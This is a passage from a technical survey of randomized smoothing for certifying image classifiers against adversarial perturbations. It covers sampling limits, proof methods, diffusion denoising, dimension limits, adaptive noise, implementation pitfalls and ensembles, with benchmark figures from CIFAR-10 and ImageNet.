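Sampling also caps the certified radius. Even if all n samples agree, the true probability could be slightly below 1, so the lower bound is only α^(1/n). With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for a base classifier that gives the same answer to every image. Raising the cap to 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, and raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million.

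*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 samples, which lowers the cap on the certified radius to 3.2σ, or 0.80 for σ = 0.25. In the paper's results, a CIFAR-10 classifier with that noise level certifies 35.3% of the test images at radius 0.75 and, because of the cap, none at radius 1.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up networks with deterministic certificates, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on the use, but lowering it reduces the certified radius only modestly. With α at one in a million, the radius for 90,000 agreeing samples drops from 0.632 to 0.628, and the cap drops from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Doubling the number of samples restores the cap to 3.81σ.

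Certification is slow, taking 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. Prediction alone is much faster because it only has to establish which class is most frequent. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close for a statistical test to settle, which happened on 12% of images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000.

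An attacker can exploit the abstentions. The certificate guarantees only that the right class keeps more than half of the probability. A change just inside the radius may leave it with barely more than half, and the prediction procedure will then often abstain. To make abstention rare, a defender can certify a larger share over a smaller radius. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the right class keeps more than half up to a radius of 0.64, and at least 60% up to 0.51. With a 60% share in a two-class task, a vote over 1,000 samples returns an answer about 99.9% of the time.

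### Earlier and looser proofs

The first proof for smoothing used differential privacy, an idea from research on confidential databases. A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one record in the database barely changes the probability of any set of results. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

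For changes up to a given length, the noise then ensures that the probability of each answer after the change is at most K times its probability before, plus a small number s, and the same holds in the other direction. The top class therefore keeps a probability of at least (p_A − s)/K, and a rival rises to at most K·p_B + s. The answer cannot change if

p_A > K²·p_B + (1 + K)·s.

More noise allows smaller values of K and s for a change of the same length. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the best choice of K and s gives a certified radius of 0.195. At that radius, the privacy argument guarantees the right class a probability of only 32%, while the exact bound guarantees at least 81%.

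Although this proof was loose, it produced the first certificates for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The defense, PixelDP, had a certified accuracy of 60% for l2 changes up to 0.1, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 8.5 points. Anything computed from a differentially private output is also differentially private, so the bound holds through every layer after the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore add the noise in a small, separately trained network placed in front of an existing ImageNet classifier, which they only had to fine-tune.

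*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres r apart, the divergence of order a is ar²/(2σ²). Running a classifier on the noisy images cannot increase this divergence, so it also limits how much the class probabilities can change. Li and colleagues derived the smallest divergence at which the top class could change, then chose the order that gives the largest radius. In the running example, this increased the radius from 0.195 to 0.516, and the exact bound of 2019 increased it to 0.641.

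They also trained the base classifier to give similar answers on clean and noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, with l2 changes up to 36/255, this gave a certified accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 53.0% for Wong and colleagues' best single network.

*Position* (2025) compares the three approaches and finds that the worst-case argument performs best. For plain Gaussian noise and l2 changes, the other two are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain useful where the worst classifier is hard to find. For example, Li and colleagues adapt their proof to Laplace noise and l1 changes, which are measured by summing the absolute changes to all coordinates. The resulting radius cannot be improved for two classes.

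*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) explains how the proofs are related. Its attacker can alter the training data as well as the input, and its defense trains on random subsets of the data with noise added to both images and labels. The Neyman–Pearson argument becomes intractable for this mixture, but Rényi divergences are easier to use because the divergence of a combined mechanism follows from those of its parts. Hockey-stick divergences characterize the tight certificates. Each gives the smallest s that works for a particular K, where K and s are the quantities in the privacy proof. The weakness of the 2018 proof came from Lecuyer and colleagues' use of a single pair of K and s and a conservative formula to connect it to the noise, not from the privacy inequality itself. The exact values of s for all K together give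 the tight bound.

### Guarantees for a single noisy draw

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues developed a theory for classifiers that predict from a single noisy draw instead of a vote in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021). They define a randomized classifier as robust if, for any two inputs at most r apart, the distributions of its answers differ by at most a set amount. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) introduced this definition, with Rényi divergence as the preferred measure of the difference, and covered a broad family of noise distributions.

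The simplest measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. For Gaussian noise it is at most

2Φ( r/(2σ) ) − 1,

and the adversarial risk exceeds the risk without an attack by no more than this amount. For r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.197, the 20 points from the overlapping clouds. A noise-injection classifier that errs 10% of the time without an attack therefore errs at most 29.7% of the time under attack.

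The exact bound lowers this to 21.7%. The total variation figure is the largest increase in error that the exact bound allows across all initial error rates, reached at about 40%. The bound allows a smaller increase for classifiers with much lower or higher initial error rates.

The exact bound also applies to averages over the data. If the error probability at an input is e without an attack, it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r/σ) after a change of length r. This function is concave in e, so an uneven spread of errors over the inputs can only lower the average of this bound. If a noise-injection classifier errs on 10% of noisy inputs on average, its adversarial risk at r = 0.25 is therefore at most 21.7%. Estimating the average error requires only one noisy copy of each test image, compared with 100,000 for a certificate, but the result applies to the data as a whole and not to any particular image.

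On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report accuracies above 82% without an attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% for changes of l2 length up to 0.5. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a length of 0.5 equals 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From training on noise to removing it

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier is usually right on noisy images. Because networks trained on clean photographs are not, Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the best noise level for each radius, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. In their summary, they attribute the figure at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, but 100,000 samples at that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.91, so the figure must come from a higher noise level.

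SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, improves the base classifier by training it on adversarial examples built against the smoothed classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 63.4% for SmoothAdv at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for plain training on noise.

The alternative is to remove the noise before classifying. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a specially trained denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. If the denoiser works badly, the certified radii shrink, but the certificates remain valid. The method made it possible to certify commercial image-recognition services without access to their networks, though its certified accuracy in that setting was lower than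 that of networks trained on noise.

Diffusion models are much better denoisers. They generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so their training already covers Gaussian noise at every level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a publicly available diffusion model and classifier without training either further. It certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best for any method and 30 points above denoised smoothing.

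Their method finds the step of the diffusion process at which the ratio of noise to image matches σ. At step t, the diffusion model is trained on √ᾱ times the clean image plus √(1 − ᾱ) times standard Gaussian noise, where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The two match when √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) equals σ. If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, ᾱ is 0.8, and the method multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, or 0.89. The model then predicts the noise in a single pass, and the method subtracts it to estimate the clean image. Removing the noise gradually over many steps would take longer and let errors accumulate.

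Hedayatnia and colleagues studied the errors that remain after denoising. A single denoising step returns the clean image plus σ times the difference between the actual and predicted noise. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ, so the classifier received images unlike those it had learned from. Carlini and colleagues had also fine-tuned classifiers on denoised images with random noise, but Hedayatnia and colleagues looked for noise that the denoiser handles badly. They drew random noise, adjusted it in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, added it to the image, denoised the result, and trained the classifier on that. One adjustment per image was enough in most of their experiments.

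### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four l2 radii. The second and third rows come from experiments by Hedayatnia and colleagues with the same classifier design.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned on random noise | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
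| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned on difficult noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The third row has the highest ImageNet figures, but they come from only 100 test images. The 74% could be anywhere from about 65% to 82% on the full test set, so it is not clearly better than the 71% that Carlini and colleagues reported with a different classifier. On CIFAR-10, the same method certified 62.8% of 500 test images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1. SmoothAdv's rate was slightly higher at radius 0.5 but only 39.6% at radius 1.

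Each figure in the table uses whichever noise level σ works best at that radius, so no row describes a single classifier. In the third row, the classifier behind the first two figures correctly classifies 79% of unaltered images, and the one behind the last two correctly classifies 68%. A defender has to fix σ in advance, so they cannot get both 74% at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 3 from the same system.

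Sun and colleagues try to overcome this by choosing σ separately for each input. As with cascades, an attacker could then change which certificate applies, so they certify the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, a second uses that σ to classify the image, and each has a certified radius. The choice of σ cannot change within the smaller of the two radii, so the system behaves there like a smoothed classifier with fixed noise, and the usual theorem applies. The chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the two procedures' chances, so each is allowed half of the total failure probability. The proof also holds when each noise level has its own network, so the system can route inputs among several models and still give valid certificates.

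On CIFAR-10, choosing σ raised the time per image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds. It spreads certified accuracy more evenly over radii but doesn't raise the peak. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system that chooses σ certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. A classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images at the first two radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but could certify none at 2. A classifier with σ fixed at 1 certified 24.0% at radius 2, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 56.0%, compared with 74.0% for the fine-tuned system.

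Faster methods have not beaten diffusion denoising on ImageNet. The certified classifier in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) runs 9 to 12 times faster than the earlier diffusion-based ImageNet methods in the paper's comparison, but it beats only the methods that don't use diffusion models.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at l1 radius 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The 81.0% is much higher than the figures in the table, but it shouldn't be ranked with them. A change with an l1 length of 3 is usually much shorter in l2 distance. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around the input. Unlike sampled certificates, its certificates therefore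 depend on how well a linear model describes the network across the whole range of the noise.

Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling, then uses held-out examples to set a safety margin for its predictions. One run of this network replaces thousands of runs of the base classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set to limit the share of inputs that pass the test even though an attack has changed their prediction. This limit was 5% in the ImageNet experiment. At radius 0.14, 56.1% of images passed the test after a single run, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% with 1,950 runs.

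That 5% is an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the held-out examples. It holds for any allowed change to those inputs, but not if the attacker can also choose which image to alter and picks one that the test wrongly approves. The 0.1% limit of an ordinary smoothing certificate holds for every image, including one the attacker has chosen.

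## What limits smoothing guarantees

For Gaussian noise of a fixed strength, the certified l2 radius depends on how often the base classifier gives each answer, and not on the size of the image. Guarantees against l-infinity changes do depend on size, because an attacker who may change each of the image's d values by up to ε can produce a change with an l2 length of ε√d. An l2 certificate of radius R therefore covers l-infinity changes only up to R/√d.

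### More pixels, smaller l-infinity guarantees

A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. The square root of that number is about 388, so an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 1/388, or 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same l2 radius guarantees an l-infinity radius of 4.6/255.

| l-infinity budget | l2 radius needed on CIFAR-10 | l2 radius needed on ImageNet | Smallest σ that allows it on ImageNet |
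|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The last column follows from the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, which is 3.81σ. The best ImageNet result quoted earlier, 29% certified accuracy at l2 radius 3, covers l-infinity changes of up to just under 2/255.

A different noise distribution would not help much. Consider a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value moves the total by about σ√d, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the total by εd, which overcomes the noise once ε is around σ/√d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, use this classifier to prove that the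 certified l-infinity radius is at most

σ / (2√(2d)) × ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B ),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes. The theorem covers noise that is drawn independently for each value from one symmetric, continuous distribution, and it requires p_A to be at least 1/2. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the limit is 0.73/255. Gaussian noise already certifies 0.42/255, so no other noise of this kind and strength could even double the radius. Some do far worse. If the noise is uniform between −b and b, the l-infinity radius is below 2b/d whatever the class probabilities are, which for σ = 0.5 is 0.003/255.

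*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It shows that, for a given gap between the top two class scores, any noise that certifies an l-infinity radius ε for all base classifiers must have a variance of at least the order of dε² in 99% of the pixels. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) treats smoothing more generally still, as a map from inputs to probability distributions, and uses the geometry of the norm to limit how well any such map can work. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists further proofs by Hayes and by Wu and colleagues.

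The impossibility results concern certificates computed from the class probabilities alone. Such a certificate must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities, including one that adds up pixel values. The results don't show that any particular smoothed network is vulnerable to l-infinity changes. They also don't apply to verifiers that examine a network's weights, or to certificates that use other measurements of the base classifier.

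Adding more noise might also offset the growth in √d. If an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a block of four, d quadruples and √d doubles. But a classifier can average each block, which halves the noise, so it tolerates twice the σ and the l-infinity radius stays the same. Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise will eventually drown out the useful information in large images, but that need not happen if the extra pixels are this redundant. Li and colleagues note that certified l2 radii are similar for small and large images, so real networks have not gained much from redundancy so far.

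### Measuring more than the class probabilities

Li and colleagues try to overcome the limit by also sampling from a second noise distribution. Suppose the base classifier is right on 60% of ordinary noise draws. The usual certificate has to allow for the worst case, which is a linear classifier. Now suppose the base classifier is right on every draw from the shorter half of the noise. A linear classifier on a large image would err about as often on the shorter draws as on the longer ones, so the second measurement rules it out. The new certificate considers only base classifiers that match both measurements, and the worst of these is less vulnerable to perturbations than the linear classifier.

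In theory, the gain can be large enough to remove the dimension limit. Li and colleagues prove an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, assuming that the base classifier is right on every noise draw up to a certain length and that a fixed share of Gaussian draws are no longer than that. This gives an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ regardless of the number of pixels, or 2.55/255 for σ = 0.5.

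The theorem requires noise whose length varies much more than that of Gaussian noise, which on a large image almost always has a length close to σ√d. Li and colleagues show that without this noise, no method can certify an l2 radius that grows in proportion to √d under their assumption.

Sampling error removes most of the theoretical gain. Even if all 100,000 samples from the second distribution agree, we can conclude only that the classifier is right with probability at least 0.99993, and in simulations this small uncertainty quickly stopped the radius from growing with √d. The method still certified larger radii than the usual method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the radii grew as the number of samples increased to 800,000. Earlier methods measured the gradient of the class probabilities instead, but according to Li and colleagues, they improved results only marginally and needed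 many samples.

### Splitting the image in two

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Xia, Yu and colleagues reduce the input's dimension instead. They split each image into two half-images, each containing one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block of pixels. A separate classifier labels noisy copies of each half, and the defense adds the two classifiers' probabilities for each class. Sun and colleagues' method of choosing σ for each input has a similar name but is unrelated.

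Suppose σ is 0.5 and each classifier is right with probability 0.9. Each half alone would be safe up to a radius of 0.64. To change the combined answer, the attacker must alter the two halves by lengths that add up to at least 1.28. The smallest such change is 0.64 in each half, which has an overall length of √(0.64² + 0.64²), or 0.91. The certified radius is therefore √2 times the usual 0.64.

However, each classifier receives only half of the pixels, so it has less information to distinguish the image from the noise. For a classifier that averages pixels, this loss exactly cancels the factor of √2. The method can help only when neighbouring pixels are redundant in ways that the original classifier does not exploit. With networks trained on noisy images, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet.

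Xia and colleagues report larger gains with diffusion denoising, such as an increase from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10, but their proof doesn't cover those experiments. The proof requires each classifier's answer to depend only on its own half of the image. In the diffusion experiments, they recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, so a change to one half can affect both answers. They justify this by assuming, without proving a bound, that an attack on the classifier has little influence on the denoiser.

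Splitting the image does not remove the dimension limit either, because the factor of √2 is the same for every image size. Xia and colleagues use a bound by Wu and colleagues to argue that even the l2 radius of ordinary smoothing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. That bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ. Their plot shows a decline because they set σ to 1/√d. Kumar and colleagues state that their limit for l2 changes does not depend on dimension.

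### What noise does to accuracy

To get a larger radius, a defender usually has to add more noise, which hides more of the image. Xia and colleagues found that the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 67.0% at σ = 0.25 to 57.2% at σ = 0.5, while the average certified radius rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Splitting the image improved the trade-off somewhat, giving the same average radius of 0.73 at σ = 0.36 with an accuracy of 61.6%. But with ordinary smoothing, an l-infinity guarantee of 4/255 on ImageNet needs a σ of at least 1.6, more than three times the highest noise level in these tests.

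More noise can also make the certified radius smaller. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies classes that occupy a bounded region of the input space. For an input at the centre of a class that fills a ball of radius 1 in 30 dimensions, the certified radius first grows with σ, then shrinks to zero at σ = 0.184, where half of the noisy copies land outside the ball. With any more noise, the smoothed classifier no longer returns the class for any input. In 3,072 dimensions, the certified radius would reach zero at σ = 0.018.

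The example keeps the base classifier fixed, but defenders can train it on noisy images or place a denoiser in front of it. Either change greatly enlarges the region in which the network gives the right class, which is how the methods described earlier can certify photographs at σ = 0.5. Neither can recover details that the noise has erased, so accuracy still falls as σ rises.

### Cheaper certificates and what they guarantee

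Certifying one input typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the base classifier, which is slow on a powerful graphics card and impractical on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds even with a small network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, reduces this to 1.4 seconds.

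The method runs the network once without noise and uses the linear approximation described earlier to derive a normal distribution for the class scores under noise. It then replaces this with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. It uses the share of samples in which the top class ranks first to calculate the confidence bound and the radius with the usual formulas.

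The confidence bound covers errors from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the error from replacing the network with a linear model. The linear model is justified only for small noise, and σ = 0.5 is not small. The paper states that the method preserves formal guarantees. Its main theorem limits the difference between the normal and Dirichlet distributions when the scores vary little, but the method doesn't reduce the radius to allow for that difference. The theorem also doesn't address the linear model's error.

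The paper's results suggest that the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, while the new fast method certified 85.4%. A certificate at radius 0 means only that the network gives the right class on more than half of the noisy copies. Sampling 100,000 copies can determine this unless the share is extremely close to half. The fast method therefore reported a majority that sampling did not find on at least 77% of the images. Its radii are not guarantees for the smoothed classifier, though the calculation might still be useful for deciding which images to sample.

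The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) are weaker by design, but there is a valid proof of their marginal guarantee, which limits the average rate of wrong approvals. To obtain this guarantee, the defender runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabeled images from the same source as the future inputs, then raises the confidence threshold until the quick test rarely approves a noisy copy of an image that has no full certificate.

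The smoothing theorem extends this result to attacked images. For l2 changes up to 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an approval rate of 2.7% on noisy copies of such images can rise to at most 5% under attack, so the defender calibrates to 2.7%. For changes up to 0.75, the rate would have to be below 0.1% to stay within the same 5% limit. Establishing a rate that low takes more than a thousand calibration images. The paper used 200 to 500 and gives no figure for the basic method at that radius.

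In the ImageNet test described earlier, the defense also used 50 runs to choose the label by vote, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. A more cautious version, which runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image, averaged 829 runs per image. It approved 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate alone. The quick test approved the extra 2.29% without a full certificate to support it.

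The 5% limit is an average over images and calibration sets, so it can be exceeded for a particular class of images or an unlucky calibration set. The paper recommends the method for uses that can tolerate some wrong approvals, such as auditing large datasets.

### Choosing the noise after looking at the input

The smoothing proof compares two noise distributions of the same shape and width, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. Some images tolerate more noise than others, so a defender might want to choose σ separately for each one. If σ depends on the input, however, the attacker's change can also alter the width of the distribution, which the proof does not allow for.

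In high dimensions, even a tiny change in the noise level σ is easy to detect. On an ImageNet input, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, which varies by only about 0.35 between draws. Raising σ by 2% makes the noise longer by 3.9, or eleven times that variation. A base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels almost perfectly by length and give a different answer for each. The certificate has to account for such classifiers, so σ may change only very slowly from one input to the next.

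*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that the problem with varying σ between inputs gets worse as the dimension grows. It also proves that, for the same σ and class probability at an input, varying σ never gives a larger certified radius than keeping it constant. Choosing σ for each input therefore helps only when the gain from a better σ outweighs the reduction in certified radius caused by varying it. Sun and colleagues avoid most of this reduction by certifying that the choice of σ stays the same near the input.

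In 2024, Lyu, Lecuyer and colleagues found a more general solution, adaptive randomized smoothing, which returns to the differential privacy argument behind the first smoothing certificates. Each step of the defense may depend on the noisy results of earlier steps but not on the original image. For example, it could use one noisy copy to decide which part of the image matters, then classify a second noisy copy of that part. The attacker's change can shift the distribution of the first copy only by a limited amount, and the same is true of the second copy for any given first copy. Privacy guarantees compose, so these limits combine into one for the whole procedure.

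For Gaussian noise, two steps with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ give the same protection as a single step with σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Two steps at σ = 0.5 therefore protect only as well as one step at σ = 0.35. Each needs σ = 0.71 to match a single step at σ = 0.5.

The extra noise can be worthwhile if the first step makes the second one easier. For example, when the first step narrows the image to a tenth of its values, the largest l2 change an l-infinity attacker can make to that part is 1/√10, or about a third, of the largest they could make to the whole image. The second step then needs only about a third of the noise for the same protection, which eases the dimension limit for images whose relevant content is in a small area.

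### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A defense can also invalidate its certificate by counting only some of the noisy copies. Suppose it discards nine out of ten, perhaps because the network is unsure about them, and the network assigns 90% of the rest to one class. That class makes up only 9% of all the copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, point out that the smoothing theorem limits how fast the 9% can change, but not the 90%. The 90% also depends on the share of copies that the defense keeps, which changes as the input moves.

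In one example, inputs lie on a line and the noise has standard deviation 1. The defense assigns noisy copies below −1 to class 0 and those above 1 to class 1, and discards the rest. At position −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes. The usual formula turns that share into a radius of 0.19, which is too large, because the answer changes at position 0, only 0.1 away. Class 0 has 18.4% of all copies, including the discarded ones, and class 1 has 13.6%. With these shares, the formula for two competing classes gives exactly 0.1.

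This repair works for any fixed filter and needs no extra runs of the network. Without it, the retained votes alone do not guarantee robustness. For any majority short of unanimity and any distance, Khilji and colleagues construct a filter for which the answer changes within that distance. The exception is a filter that keeps a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, such as the set of all images with values between 0 and 1. For these filters, the usual formula is valid for the retained votes.

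The error affected AuditVotes, a published defense that can discard noisy copies on which the network's confidence is 90% or less. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the calculation from retained votes gave 60.07%, while the valid calculation certified 32.02%. Smoothing without a filter certified 39.17%, so the filter lowered the result by about seven points instead of raising it by about 21. Khilji and colleagues then searched for failures on 128 images selected without looking at the model's output, and confirmed that the answer changed inside the claimed radius for 12 of them.

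For some non-convex filters, limiting how widely the retained noise spreads makes it possible to certify the retained votes directly. With one such filter, this method certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the repaired calculation. Smoothing without a filter certified more images than either, at 948.

### Ideal noise and real computers

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Floating-point numbers are spaced more finely for small values than for large ones. Suppose a program adds noise to a pixel in 32-bit floating point and gets a result near 0.1. If the pixel was black, with value 0, the result is the noise itself and can be any multiple of 2⁻²⁷. If the pixel was mid-grey, with value 0.5, the noise was near −0.4, where the spacing is four times coarser, so the result is always a multiple of 2⁻²⁵. The last digits of the noisy image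 therefore contain traces of the original. A base classifier that used them could distinguish inputs that would be nearly indistinguishable under exact arithmetic.

When a computer adds noise to an image, rounding can leave traces of the original image in the last digits of the sum. Voráček and Hein showed in 2023 that this can produce false certificates. An ordinary network is unlikely to depend on these digits, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier, and nobody checks each network for this behaviour. The defender can fix the problem by restricting both the image and the noise to the same evenly spaced grid of values, so that every sum is exact and contains no trace of the original, and then computing the certificate for this discrete noise. This works with almost no loss of speed or radius. The rest of the calculation can also introduce errors. Khilji and colleagues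 use arithmetic with guaranteed error limits to turn their vote counts into radii, but note that this doesn't validate the noise generation or the running of the model.

The random numbers can be faulty. If a generator is supposed to produce noise with σ = 0.5 but produces 0.45, the network receives clearer images and the formula multiplies by too large a σ, which overstates every radius by 11%. An attacker who can tamper with the generator can cause such errors deliberately, and the certificates will still look normal. Statistical tests of the noise can detect crude faults. The defender should use a cryptographic generator with a secret seed so that an attacker can't predict the noise. The defender also has to protect the generator from tampering as carefully as the model.

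## Smoothing an ensemble instead of a single model

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the base classifier can be an ensemble of k networks. Every network scores each noisy copy of the input, the ensemble averages the scores, and the class with the highest average gets one vote. The sampling procedure and the formula for the radius stay the same. Each vote takes k network runs instead of one, but the averaged score varies less under noise than a single network's score, which can give the right class a larger share of the votes.

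### From steadier scores to a larger radius

Take a task with two classes, where a member's margin is the right class's score minus the wrong class's. Suppose that, over the random noise at one input, each of k members has a margin with mean m and variance v, and the margins of any two members have correlation c. The variance of their sum has k terms of size v, one for each member, and k(k − 1) terms of size cv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the average margin has variance

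( kv + k(k − 1)cv ) / k² = v × ( 1 + (k − 1)c ) / k.

If ten members each have variance v and pairwise correlation c = 0.5, the variance of their average is 55% of v. Adding members can't reduce it below cv, because averaging doesn't remove variation that the members share.

If the margin is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the base classifier is right with probability p = Φ(m/s). The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is therefore σm/s, which is inversely proportional to s. Reducing the variance to 55% of its original value reduces s to 74% and makes the radius 35% larger. The table starts from a member that classifies 70% of noisy copies correctly, with σ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, and ignores sampling error.

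| Members | Variance compared with one member | Right under noise | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70.0% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 67% | 74.0% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 55% | 76.0% | 0.35 |
| 50 | 51% | 76.9% | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 77.1% | 0.37 |

Ten members provide 84% of the largest possible gain in radius, and the next forty add almost nothing.

If m is negative, lower variance reduces the right class's share. With ten members, a share of 40% would drop to 37%. When all the members are alike, this doesn't reduce certified accuracy, because in a two-class task an input with a share below one half has no certificate anyway. When the members differ, averaging can remove a certificate that the best member alone would have given an input.

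### Ten networks instead of one

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) derived the variance formula in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* and tested it on networks that differed only in their random training seed. For one example input and 1,000 noisy copies, averaging 50 networks raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%. Averaging helps more because it increases p itself, whereas extra samples only make the estimate of p more precise. The effect is strongest for inputs near the decision boundary.

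Their main CIFAR-10 experiment averaged ten ResNet-110 networks with equal weights and tested the ensemble on 500 test images with σ = 0.5. They used three training methods: plain training on noisy images, SmoothAdv, and consistency training, which penalizes a network for changing its answer between noisy copies of the same image. The last column gives the average certified radius over all test images, counting errors and abstentions as zero.

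| Training | Networks | Certified at 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% | 0.535 |
| Noisy images | 10 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 0.648 |
| Consistency | 1 | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% | 0.708 |
| Consistency | 10 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% | 0.756 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% | 0.707 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% | 0.730 |

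The average radius grew by 21% with plain training, 7% with consistency training and 3% with SmoothAdv. The paper's summary gives the range as 5% to 21%, which leaves out SmoothAdv. The better training methods probably gain less from ensembling because they already make each network's predictions vary less under noise.

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks with consistency training and σ = 1 certified 28.6% of images at radius 2, compared with 24.4% for a single network. Variation between random seeds is too small to explain gains of this kind. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, 50 single ResNet-20 networks trained on noisy images had a mean certified accuracy of 43.7% at radius 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, while ensembles of five averaged 51.0%.

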